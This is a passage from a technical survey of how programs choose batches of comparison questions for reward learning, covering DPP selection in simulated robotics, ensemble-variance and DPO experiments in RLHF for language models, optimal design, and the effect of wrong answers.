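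Biyik and colleagues also give a slower algorithm with a better guarantee of e^k, or about 22,000 for a batch of ten. It first solves an easier problem in which the batch may contain fractions of questions, as long as the fractions add up to k. It then puts the question with the largest fraction into the batch, adjusts the DPP for that choice, and repeats the process for the remaining k − 1 places. They prove that each step loses at most a factor of e, about 2.7. No practical algorithm is likely to do much better in the worst case, since even getting within a factor of 2^(ck), for some positive constant c, is known to be hard.

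Biyik and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with the slower one on 200 random questions with equal scores, 100 times for each batch size. The slower algorithm found a batch at least as good as the greedy one in 93 per cent of runs with k = 3 and 97 per cent with k = 20. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often the slower algorithm's batch was better. The slower algorithm takes far more computation for large batches, and they used the greedy algorithm in all their reward-learning experiments.

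### How the method compared with the older rules

The 2024 experiments covered five simulated tasks: a Fetch robot arm reaching for an object, driving, tossing an object into a basket, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and swimming. For each task, Biyik and colleagues drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a person for each. Each simulated person answered six batches of ten questions from every method, or nine batches in Lunar Lander, which has six features and is harder to learn. All the methods scored questions by mutual information, and the pool, shortlist and sample of weight vectors were each the same size as in 2018.

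For comparison, Biyik and colleagues added a method that searches directly for the batch with the highest joint mutual information. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate solution and sometimes accepts a worse one, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck. Given unlimited time it could do very well, but they allowed it only as much time as the slowest of the other batch methods took.

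The DPP method learned significantly faster than every other batch method in four of the five tasks (p < 0.005). The exception was Lunar Lander, where successive elimination did best. The overall ranking, from best to worst, was:

1. the DPP method
2. successive elimination
3. simulated annealing
4. boundary medoids
5. medoids
6. greedy selection

Successive elimination beat the other three older rules in every task. It also beat simulated annealing in every task except driving, where the two were about equal. The ranking of simulated annealing and boundary medoids was less consistent, since boundary medoids did better in swimming.

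These tests are more convincing than the ones from 2018 because they don't count several checkpoints from one run as separate evidence. Each simulated person contributed one number per method, the area under the alignment score curve, and the test compared methods on the same person. With 100 pairs, however, even a small difference can be highly significant, so p < 0.005 gives little information about how many questions the DPP method saves.

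As in 2018, the simulated people never made a mistake, which favours varied batches. The experiments don't show whether the DPP method would still outperform the other methods if some answers were wrong.

The DPP method's lead doesn't seem to depend on how the program scores questions. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared the method with the four older rules using volume removal instead of mutual information. They used four tasks, a pool of 100,000 questions and 100 simulated people per task, who again answered without errors. After 30 questions, the DPP method had a significantly higher alignment score than every older rule in every task (p < 0.05), except that it only matched successive elimination in an artificial linear system.

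For that comparison, they also simulated another 100 people per task to choose the score exponent. They chose 1 for the linear system and tossing, 4 for the robot arm and 0 for driving, but found that the choice made little difference. With an exponent of 0, the program doesn't use the scores after making the shortlist and selects only for variety. The shortlist already seems to keep out most uninformative questions. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues used an exponent of 1 throughout.

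The 2019 paper also extends the convergence theorem for greedy selection and successive elimination to the DPP method, arguing that the program always begins a batch with the highest-scoring question. The extension has the same weakness as the original, which is that it doesn't count what the other k − 1 questions contribute. It also fails when the score exponent is 0, as it was for driving, because the scores then have no effect on which question comes first.

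### Computing time and batch size

The DPP method takes about as long as the simpler rules. The table gives the average time, in seconds, to produce one question in the 2024 experiments reported by Biyik and colleagues.

| Task | One question at a time | DPP | Successive elimination | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm | too slow to measure | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Driving | 36.42 | 2.89 | 3.23 | 3.28 |
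| Tossing | 46.21 | 2.89 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Lunar Lander | 69.42 | 3.04 | 3.36 | 3.33 |
| Swimming | 146.32 | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.29 |

The other three older rules took between 2.85 and 3.36 seconds. Compared with asking one question at a time, the DPP method was about 13 times faster in driving and 51 times faster in swimming. Part of this gain comes from the ready-made pool, as in 2018.

Biyik and colleagues also compared how much the program had learned after a given amount of time, rather than after a given number of questions. Over the first four minutes, the program had clearly learned more with the DPP method than with either random questions or one-at-a-time learning. At the speeds in the table, the DPP method can produce about 80 driving questions in four minutes, while the one-at-a-time method produces six or seven.

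However, a simulated person answers at once, while a real one has to watch two trajectories. If that took ten seconds per question, each driving question would take about 13 seconds in total with the DPP method and 46 without batches. The speedup would shrink from 13 times to less than four, but it would still matter to the person, who with the DPP method would spend most of the session answering rather than waiting.

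Biyik and colleagues repeated the driving task 100 times for each of several batch sizes k, with a shortlist of 20 × k questions each time. Larger batches reduced the computing time per question but made each question less useful. If a batch of any size takes about 29 seconds to prepare, as a batch of ten does in driving, each question would take roughly 6 seconds to prepare with k = 5 and 1.5 seconds with k = 20.

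The best value of k depends on the situation. A large batch works well when several people answer in parallel or the model takes a long time to retrain, while a small batch works better when one person is answering and their patience limits the number of questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* suggests that the simpler rules may be preferable for large batches or when the user wants to avoid tuning the DPP's settings.

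Like the 2018 paper, the 2024 paper keeps k fixed during a session and proposes starting with small batches as future work. Magaldi and Dubus (2026), in *Determinantal point process sampling for bioacoustic active learning*, tested this idea on a different problem, training a program to recognise animal sounds from recordings that experts label. Their system uses a DPP to choose recordings in batches of 25 until it has 100 labels, then 50 at a time until it has 300, and then 75 at a time up to a limit of 500.

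They scored each version by its average accuracy over the course of learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full system, which uses growing batches, scored 0.502 averaged over four datasets and five repeats. With batches fixed at 50, it scored 0.488 and did worse on all four. Starting from no labels, the growing batches take 11 rounds and the fixed ones take 10, so the improvement probably comes mainly from updating the model more often at the start.

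Removing the DPP reduced the score further, to 0.464, but the effect varied greatly between datasets. On one set of bird recordings the score fell from 0.608 to 0.541, while on a set of whale calls it hardly changed. Magaldi and Dubus suggest that variety matters most when the recordings are very diverse or when some kinds are rare. The same may be true of comparison questions, though nobody has tested this. It would help explain why the DPP method wasn't the best in every robotics task.

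### What the robotics experiments leave out

Biyik and colleagues' evidence for the DPP method comes entirely from simulated people who make no mistakes. The only real people in their paper are the ten from the 2018 study, who answered questions chosen by successive elimination.

The features were also made by hand, and the DPP method uses them both to represent the reward and to judge which questions are similar. If a person cares about something the features omit, such as how smoothly the robot arm moves, two questions that differ only in smoothness will have identical features, so the program will avoid putting both in the same batch.

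The tasks were also small, with three to six features and trajectories of 2 to 19 time steps. Biyik and colleagues shortened the trajectories so that the one-at-a-time method could construct its questions in a reasonable time. The batch methods don't need this restriction because they choose from a pool, so longer tasks would be a natural next test. The software library *APReL* (2021) includes the DPP method, the older rules and one-at-a-time learning, so it can serve as a starting point for that test.

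### Sampling possible answers instead of measuring distance

The DPP method uses distance to estimate how much two questions overlap. Another approach is to work out what would still be useful to learn if the program already had an answer to the first question. The program can sample possible answers to that question, using the probabilities implied by its current belief.

Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, developed this idea for general active learning, where a program asks for labels on examples. After choosing the first example, the program makes several copies of its model and gives each copy a possible label for that example, sampled from the model's current predictions. It updates each copy as if the label were real and chooses the second example by its average score across the copies. It repeats this process until the batch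 is full, then asks for the real labels, which replace the sampled ones.

The earlier example with two equally likely candidates shows how this handles overlap. Suppose the program scores questions by mutual information about the weights and has chosen the question whose answer is "first" with probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under the other. If the sampled answer is "first", the belief in that copy of the model moves from 50/50 to 90/10. Asking the same question again is then worth 0.21 bits, and by symmetry the value is the same if the sampled answer is "second". The full joint calculation gave the same value.

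If the person gave the more likely answer only 60 per cent of the time, the repeat would keep nearly all its value, 0.028 of 0.029 bits. A DPP gives a repeated question no value in either case. Sampling answers also avoids the problem with swapped trajectories, because an answer to either version changes the belief in the same way.

Hu and Mussmann's main method uses a different score, which measures how much information a label would give about the labels of a separate set of examples, rather than about the model's parameters. The program therefore doesn't use labels to learn parameters that have no effect on its predictions. They prove that the expected loss from using a limited number of sampled versions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. They used ten versions in their main experiments. A variant that needs less computation, which uses only the most likely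 label for each example, performed somewhat worse.

For a batch of 20 with ten versions, the method takes about 200 times as much computation as taking the top-scoring examples, although the versions can run in parallel and each update adds only one example. It still scales far better than the joint scoring in *BatchBALD*. Hu and Mussmann point out that the number of model samples needed to estimate joint probabilities accurately grows exponentially with the batch size. In their tests with batches of 20, their own method finished all ten rounds before *BatchBALD* finished its first. The same difficulty may have limited the performance of simulated annealing in the robotics experiments, where the program had to estimate joint information from 1,000 weight vectors.

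They tested the method on 11 classification datasets. Three contained images, such as photographs from wildlife cameras, three contained text, such as news articles and online comments, and five were tables of data on subjects such as credit card fraud and airline passengers' satisfaction. The program trained a simple classifier, using features from large pre-trained models for the images and text. The method was the best or statistically tied with the best in 99.7 per cent of comparisons with methods based on the same kind of probabilistic reasoning, and in 87.6 per cent of comparisons with simpler heuristics. In a separate test, choosing examples in batches of 20 worked almost as well as choosing them one at a time.

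None of these datasets involved comparisons between two behaviours, and the rival methods didn't include a DPP. The approach could be adapted to reward learning. The program would sample a weight vector from its belief, use the answer model to simulate the answers of a person with those weights, and reweight its existing sample of vectors after each answer. Rescoring the whole pool of 500,000 questions at every step would lose much of the time that batching saves, but the program could rescore only the shortlist of 200. It is an open question whether the resulting batches would be better than those from a DPP.

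## Choosing batches of comparisons for language models

Developers of language models also learn reward functions from comparisons, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each comparison question has a prompt, such as a request to summarise an article, and two responses from the language model. A reward model learns from people's answers how to score any response to any prompt, and the developers then train the language model to write responses with higher scores. This can take hundreds of thousands of answers, so even a modest improvement in the choice of questions could save a lot of work.

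The DPP method and its older alternatives measure the distance between questions using a few hand-designed features. No such set of features exists for prose, so choosing questions for language models requires another way to identify which are informative and which overlap.

### A reward model without hand-made features

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual design. Developers take a trained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small component called a head. The head turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a score. This representation takes the place of φ(ξ). If the head is linear, the reward is again a weighted sum of features, and a question again depends only on the feature difference ψ. But language models have far more features. The 7-billion-parameter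 version of LLaMA has 4,096, while the robotics tasks had between three and six.

Developers usually train the whole network, not just the head, so the features change as answers come in. Two questions that are close together before an update may be far apart after it.

Sampling the belief with a Metropolis algorithm is also impractical for a network with billions of parameters. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same answers but started from different random parameters. The models tend to agree on comparisons whose outcome is clear from those answers and to disagree on others. Each model stands in for one sampled weight vector, although the ensemble is not guaranteed to represent the belief in the right proportions.

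Finally, the program updates the models by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that make the observed answers more probable. Updating after every answer would be slow, so working in batches is normal.

### Asking where a hundred reward models disagree

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested an ensemble of 100 members on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Their program works through prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Every member predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other, and the program asks about the pair whose predictions have the highest variance:

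score(Y, Y′) = Var_Z [P(Y preferred to Y′ | prompt, Z)],

where Z is the number of the ensemble member.

If the ensemble had only two members, and they gave the answer "first" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance would be 0.16. It would be 0.0006 for the near tie described earlier, where both probabilities are close to 0.5, and zero for two identical responses. Like mutual information, the score is therefore low when the answer is unpredictable only because the person is undecided.

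However, the two scores are not equivalent. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 have a variance of 0.0025, and so do probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88. The mutual information is about 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.03 bits for the second, because a surprising answer gives more information when the person rarely makes mistakes. Choosing by variance therefore undervalues questions like the second.

Training 100 separate models of this size would be impractical, so the members share one language model and differ only in their heads. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the answers to correct the first. The correction is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, so the random networks make the members disagree there. The small networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5 per cent, and each response passes through the shared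 language model only once.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." These pairs come from the start of training, when all the heads were still random. At that stage the variance is probably a rough measure of how different two responses are, and it reflects what the program has yet to learn only after answers have come in.

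### What the tenfold gain measures

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting answers, with 200,000 training prompts:

- In offline RLHF, the original language model writes all the responses. The program then trains the reward model on the answers and uses it to train the language model.
- In periodic RLHF, the program repeats this process after every 400 batches, or 25,600 answers. The latest language model writes the next set of responses.
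- In online RLHF, the program adjusts both models after every batch of 64, and asks about two of the 16 responses at random.
- In information-directed exploration, the program does the same but asks about the pair with the highest variance.

A simulator, not a person, answered every question. It was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the difference between the scores into a probability with the logistic formula, and drew the answer at random with that probability. Unlike the simulated people in most of the robotics experiments, this simulator makes mistakes, but only in the way the answer model predicts.

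Asghari and colleagues measured success by the win rate, the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the simulator would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 answers, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. They also project a thousandfold gain, in which information-directed exploration with a million answers would match offline RLHF with a billion. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many answers as they had training prompts, so it is much more speculative than the tenfold result.

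The tenfold figure combines the gain from choosing questions well with the gain from updating the models as answers arrive, which offline RLHF doesn't do. Online RLHF, which uses random pairs, is a better baseline for measuring the gain from choosing questions. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from both online learning and the choice of pairs. They plot the win rates but don't say how many answers the variance rule alone saves. They credit part of the success of online learning to a small positive constant added to every training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through. They developed all four methods by trial and error and deliberately left out details that others would need to reproduce the results.

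### Nothing prevents overlap between prompts

The program chooses the best pair of responses for each of the 64 prompts separately. It asks only one question per prompt, so it can't ask about two similar pairs for the same prompt, but it doesn't compare questions across prompts.

Two prompts about mathematics, for example, might each produce a pair in which one response explains its steps and the other only states the result. If the ensemble's predictions are uncertain about whether people want the explanation, both pairs will score highly, but the answer to the second comparison will largely repeat the answer to the first. Greedy selection can therefore choose redundant questions even when every question must come from a different prompt.

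The damage is probably limited. The prompts are in random order and cover writing, coding, science and many other subjects, so each batch is likely to have some variety. The batches are also small compared with the whole session, which has about 312 of them for 20,000 answers. The damage might be greater if the same program had to choose thousands of questions before any answers came back.

In principle, the ensemble could also measure overlap, because Kirsch and colleagues' joint score requires only each member's predictions, with no hand-made features. But answers can provide at most log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits about which of 100 equally likely members is right. At 0.53 bits per answer, about a dozen questions could provide all of this, and the joint score would then help little in choosing the rest of a batch of 64. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

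### Where random choice did as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active and random choice directly and found little benefit from active choice. They used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model itself as an implicit reward model:

r(x, y) = β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

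where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability under the current model, π_ref is the probability under the model before DPO, and β is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

Oh and colleagues' active method has two stages. The program first estimates the entropy of the model's responses to each prompt, by averaging the negative log-probabilities of a sample of responses, and keeps the prompts with the highest values. It then asks about the pairs of responses to these prompts with the largest difference in implicit reward. The random method picks pairs at random. Both methods used the same pool of prompts, starting model and number of labelled pairs, and both ran for 625 training steps. Each combination was run three times.

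The experiments tested four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. Each task had 10,000 examples. As in the Gemma experiments, other models rather than people answered the comparison questions. Three were reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety). The others were versions of GPT-5, which read both responses and named the better one.

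A win rate of 0.5 means that the judge preferred the trained model no more often than the starting model. For harmlessness, each method had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. For general instructions, random choice had the higher average in six of nine. Its advantage was most consistent when GPT-5 models were the judges, as the table shows.

| Task | Language model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
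|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 0.534 | 0.491 |

Active choice also took about 20 times as long, because the program had to generate and score extra candidates. Each round of questions and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds without it.

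Active choice helped most clearly by avoiding collapse. Oh and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, random choice lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while accuracy hardly changed with active choice. They conclude that active choice may make fragile training more stable.

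The evidence for this is weak. The average fall of 9.6 points had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across three runs, as one would expect if one run had collapsed and the other two had been fine. The opposite also happened on general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, where Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active choice and gained 1.1 with random choice.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

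Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, had more success with DPO. They also use a variance, but they calculate it from a single reward model's predictions, not from disagreement within an ensemble. They generate several responses to a prompt, use the model to predict the preference p for every ordered pair, and average (p − ½)². This preference variance is low if the responses are all about equally good, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 only if every comparison is one-sided.

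For example, suppose the language model writes five responses to each of two prompts, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer a good response to a bad one 90 per cent of the time. If the first prompt has one good response and four bad ones, its preference variance is 0.064. If the second has two good responses and three bad ones, the variance is 0.096. The gap between the best and worst response is the same for both prompts, so choosing by the largest gap wouldn't distinguish them.

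Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO training update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Training on prompts with little variance therefore can't change the model much. This is only an upper limit, so prompts with high variance aren't guaranteed to be useful.

They trained two language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance and compared them with models trained on a random half. The models trained on the selected prompts had higher win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length, in all four tests, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. In this experiment, the reward model that selected the prompts also decided which response counted as better.

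In another experiment, they used stored labels from the UltraFeedback dataset. Training on the 10 per cent of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 37.0 per cent, compared with 36.4 per cent for the full dataset. This would be stronger evidence for the method if they had also tested a random 10 per cent, which might have done nearly as well. They describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them.

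### Why the results differ

The results from Asghari and colleagues and Oh and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold gain is over offline training, while Oh and colleagues gave the random method all the advantages of online training. Still, only Asghari and colleagues found that choosing pairs actively helped, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

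Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the candidate pool, because the current model writes all the responses and so even a random pair is relevant to what the model needs to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random pairs in the Gemma experiments also came from the current model, and the variance rule still did better. The size of the pool may also matter. The variance rule could choose from 120 pairs per prompt, but Oh and colleagues don't say how many pairs their program could choose from.

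The choice of evaluator seems less important. In both experiments, models provided the answers and judged the results. Active choice did worst with the GPT-5 judges, so poor judges don't explain its failure. A weak judge can still mislead. In one run with Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing while the win rate rose above 0.70. A separate test of general ability, which the Gemma experiments lacked, would be a useful check on their win rates.

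The training method is a more likely cause. With a separate reward model, the program can use what it learns from one answer to score other responses. In online RLHF, the language model typically trains on four different pairs for each answer, only one of which the simulator has judged. With DPO, the labelled pairs are the only training data, so if the program selects unusual prompts, the language model trains on an unusual sample. Asghari and colleagues also tried methods without a reward model and found them much less effective. Selection can still help with DPO, as the preference variance results show.

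The most important difference may be how each program estimates uncertainty. Neither stage of the method that Oh and colleagues tested measures the program's uncertainty about the person's preferences. A prompt can have high entropy just because there are many good ways to respond to it. The entropy formula, as they write it, also doesn't adjust for response length, so it would favour prompts with long responses.

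The second stage selects pairs for which the model predicts a clear winner. DPO scales each update by the probability the model assigned to the opposite answer. If the model predicts "first" with probability 0.88, the scale is 0.12 when the answer is "first" and 0.88 when it is "second". If "first" is the answer 88% of the time, the scale averages 0.21, compared with 0.5 for a pair where the model gives each answer equal probability. The selected pairs therefore produce large updates only when the model's confident prediction is wrong.

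Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. One way to investigate it would be to train a separate reward model with an ensemble of heads in Oh and colleagues' setting, then compare their selection rule with ensemble variance. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, which does not select for variety.

### Choosing questions with an information matrix

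Optimal design, a branch of statistics, offers a way to choose a whole batch that accounts for overlap. It starts from the information matrix, which records how precisely a set of answers would determine each combination of reward weights. Under the logistic model, Liu and colleagues give the contribution of one question as

I(ψ) = p (1 − p) ψψᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability of the answer "first" and ψψᵀ is the matrix formed by multiplying every pair of entries in ψ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 for a 90/10 choice and about 0.01 for a 99/1 choice. The best questions are therefore close calls between very different responses. A close call between two nearly identical responses adds almost nothing, because ψ is close to zero.

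The program adds up the matrices for a batch and looks for the batch whose sum has the largest determinant. This is called D-optimal design. After enough answers, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and a larger determinant makes the ellipsoid's volume smaller.

Suppose there are two features and three possible questions, and the two answers to each question are equally likely. Question A has ψ = (1, 0), B has (1, 0.1) and C has (0, 0.8). For a batch of A and B, the determinant is 0.000625, since both questions are almost entirely about the first feature. For A and C it is 0.04, which is 64 times as large.

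The determinant of a DPP kernel also favours varied batches, but the information matrix avoids two of the kernel's weaknesses. Swapping the two responses leaves ψψᵀ unchanged, so both versions count as the same question. Repeating a question can also be worthwhile with the information matrix, since adding a second copy of A to the batch of A and C doubles the determinant to 0.08, whereas the kernel rules out exact copies.

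*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this approach with batches of varying size. The program collects pairs of trajectories, chooses the most informative pairs with an approximate D-optimal design, and gathers the answers in parallel. The average batch size grows almost in proportion to session length, so even a long session needs only a few updates.

With a language model, the method works best if the developers keep the features fixed and train only a linear head. If they train the whole network, ψ changes and the information matrix becomes out of date. Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how well the approximation works for deep networks. Having many features is also a problem, because with 4,096 features the determinant is zero until the program has asked at least 4,096 questions, unless it starts from a matrix that represents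 prior information.

### A guarantee that depends on the problem

D-optimal design is meant to estimate all the weights accurately, but a program may only need to predict which response people prefer. Zhao and Jun (2026) use this difference in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. For each possible question, their program calculates a confidence interval for w · ψ, the difference in reward. If the whole interval is above or below zero, the program can already predict which response is better and doesn't need to ask, however wide the interval is.

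For example, suppose the estimated difference is 2 for one question, give or take 1.5, and 0.1 for another, give or take 0.4. The first interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the preference is already clear. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so it's still unclear which response is better. A program that tries to reduce the widest interval would nevertheless ask the first question.

Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of a problem with the quantity

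ρ* = min_λ max_ψ [ψᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ ψ / (w · ψ)²].

Here λ is the share of answers that the program devotes to each question, and H(λ) is the resulting information matrix per answer. The numerator is the uncertainty about one question, and the denominator is the square of the true difference in reward. The best λ makes the hardest question as easy as possible.

The program can't calculate this directly because w is unknown. It starts with a warm-up set of questions to get a rough estimate, then works in rounds. In each round, it allocates answers using the current estimate, stops targeting the questions it has settled, and halves the difference in reward it tries to detect. At the end, it asks all the questions from these rounds again and estimates the weights from the new answers alone, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the answers used in the estimate didn't influence the choice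 of questions.

Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the program predicts every preference in the pool correctly after a number of answers whose main term is proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning were based on the worst possible problem, so they were no better for easy problems than for hard ones. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same reliability can reduce the ρ* term by more than a factor that depends on how decisive the person is. This factor is about 1.4 if the person's clearest preference is 90/10, and about 19 if it is 99.3/0.7.

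They also propose a simpler greedy rule: choosing the question whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. In one example, each of d features has its own question. The difference in reward is 1 for every question except one, where it is a small number ε. A method that reduces the widest interval needs about d/ε² answers, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

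The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The reward must be linear in fixed features, the answer model must be correct, and no two responses in a pair may be exactly equal in value. The program must also be given, in advance, a rough estimate of how decisive the clearest preferences are. The most important assumption for mistaken answers is that each answer is independent, even when the program asks the same question many times. If a person misunderstands a question and gives the same false answer every time, repeating the question only increases the program's confidence in the mistake.

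The guaranteed method can require many repetitions. Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of it only on artificial data, with 100 questions and up to 20,000 answers, or an average of 200 per question. Because the method is designed to get every preference right, it also uses most of its answers on nearly equal options, where answers are least reliable and the choice matters least to the person.

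The final goal is a better language model, and Zhao and Jun say it is still unclear how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model that learns from it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) similarly says that earlier optimal-design methods mainly aim to learn preferences or reward models rather than to produce a better language model. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) works on the language model more directly, rewarding it for exploring kinds of responses that past comparisons have left uncertain. He reports that this method needs less data than existing ones.

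### Tests with human answers

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on human answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a linear head in batches of 50, using features from a small Gemma model with fixed parameters. Across 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved slowly.

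They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models rated the greedy rule's picks higher on average than those of every alternative, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These are stored answers, with one fixed label for each pair, so the program can't repeat a question to check the answer. The test also doesn't show how people would respond to a session full of close comparisons, because people in the original study answered whatever pairs they were given, while a program using the greedy rule would choose hard ones.

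*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports less encouraging results, for recorded trajectories rather than text. In its main experiments, where simulated answers always favour the trajectory with the higher reward, its active method matched or beat other algorithms in most tasks, though not always the version of itself that chose comparisons at random. When the comparison was repeated with labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted the labels well, and none did better with active choice than with random choice. The method assumes that a single person gives all the answers, so it treats disagreements between annotators as mistakes.

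## How a probabilistic learner absorbs a wrong answer

Most of the programs described so far treat every answer as evidence and rely on later answers to outweigh the mistakes, without ever deciding that a particular answer is false. How well this works depends on how reliable the program assumes the person to be, and on whether her mistakes follow the pattern in the answer model.

### One false answer

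In the example with two equally likely candidates, call them A and B and suppose that A is the truth. The person gives the answer that fits her true weights with probability 0.9, so each answer shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards A or B. A false answer moves the odds of A to B from 1:1 to 1:9. If the next answer is correct, the odds return to 1:1, and a second correct answer moves them to 9:1. One mistake therefore wastes two answers, the false one and the one that cancels it.

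A program that assumes the person never errs would give A a probability of zero after the first false answer. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no number of later correct answers could raise it. In this example, the next correct answer would rule out B as well and leave no candidates. With thousands of candidates, some wrong ones usually remain, and the program recommends a behaviour that suits one of them.

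Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, simulated the effect of wrong answers. A program asked comparison questions to find a simulated person's favourite among 1,000 options, and the person answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time. A method that treated every answer as certain found the favourite in 60 per cent of runs when the options had three features, and in 28 per cent when they had six. A Bayesian method that allowed for errors succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent. With six features, the method that treated answers as certain stopped after about 17 questions, compared with 36 for the Bayesian method, because it ruled out so much after each answer.

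### Trusting the person too much or too little

Suppose the program allows for errors but assumes the person is right 99 per cent of the time. One false answer now moves the odds to 1:99. A correct answer still brings them back to 1:1, so in this simple example the program recovers as quickly as before. However, it may stop asking questions before it gets that correct answer.

The table shows what happens if the person is really right 90 per cent of the time and the program stops once it gives one candidate a probability of at least 95 per cent. The "lead" is the number of answers for one candidate minus the number for the other.

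| Assumed reliability | Lead needed to stop | Average number of answers | Chance of choosing the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 4 | 5 | 0.02% |

If the program has to guess how reliable the person is, a low guess is safer, because it only leads to extra questions, while a high guess leads to wrong conclusions.

In one kind of answer model, a wrong guess doesn't even change which candidate comes out ahead. Suppose the person errs with the same probability ρ on every question. If all candidates start out equally likely, the belief in each is proportional to

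(ρ / (1 − ρ))^m,

where m is the number of answers that contradict the candidate. For any error rate below one half, the candidate with the fewest contradictions has the highest probability. The assumed rate affects only how far ahead it is.

Escamocher and colleagues use this count directly, so their program needs no estimate of the error rate. It keeps every candidate that contradicts at most two more answers than the best candidate, and stops when they all rank the same option first. When 10 per cent of answers were wrong, the method was as accurate as the Bayesian one and took about 0.04 seconds per question instead of 2.6 to 5.5.

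The margin of two still rests on an unstated assumption about how reliably the person answers. In a test with four features, the program always found the favourite when the error rate was 15 per cent or less, but its success rate fell to 94 per cent at an error rate of 20 per cent and 88 per cent at 25 per cent. Escamocher and colleagues point out that a less reliable person requires a wider margin.

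### Close calls and slips

A constant error rate differs greatly from the logistic model, in which most errors happen when the two trajectories have similar rewards. Suppose A favours the first trajectory by some difference in reward and B favours the second by the same amount. The table shows the factor by which one answer changes the odds between A and B. The last column is for a mixture, in which the person guesses at random on 5 per cent of questions and follows the logistic model on the rest.

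| Difference in reward | Logistic model | Constant 10% errors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 2.2 | 9 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 403 | 9 | 36 |

Each of the simple models is vulnerable to a different kind of mistake. If the person presses the wrong button on the easiest question, a program with the logistic model changes the odds by a factor of 403 in the wrong direction. It then needs three correct answers to questions of the 2.2 kind before the truth is more probable again. A program that assumes a constant error rate needs only two. But if the person is nearly indifferent, it treats a nearly random answer as strong evidence. The mixture limits both kinds of damage, since even an answer to the easiest question can't change the odds by more than a factor of 39.

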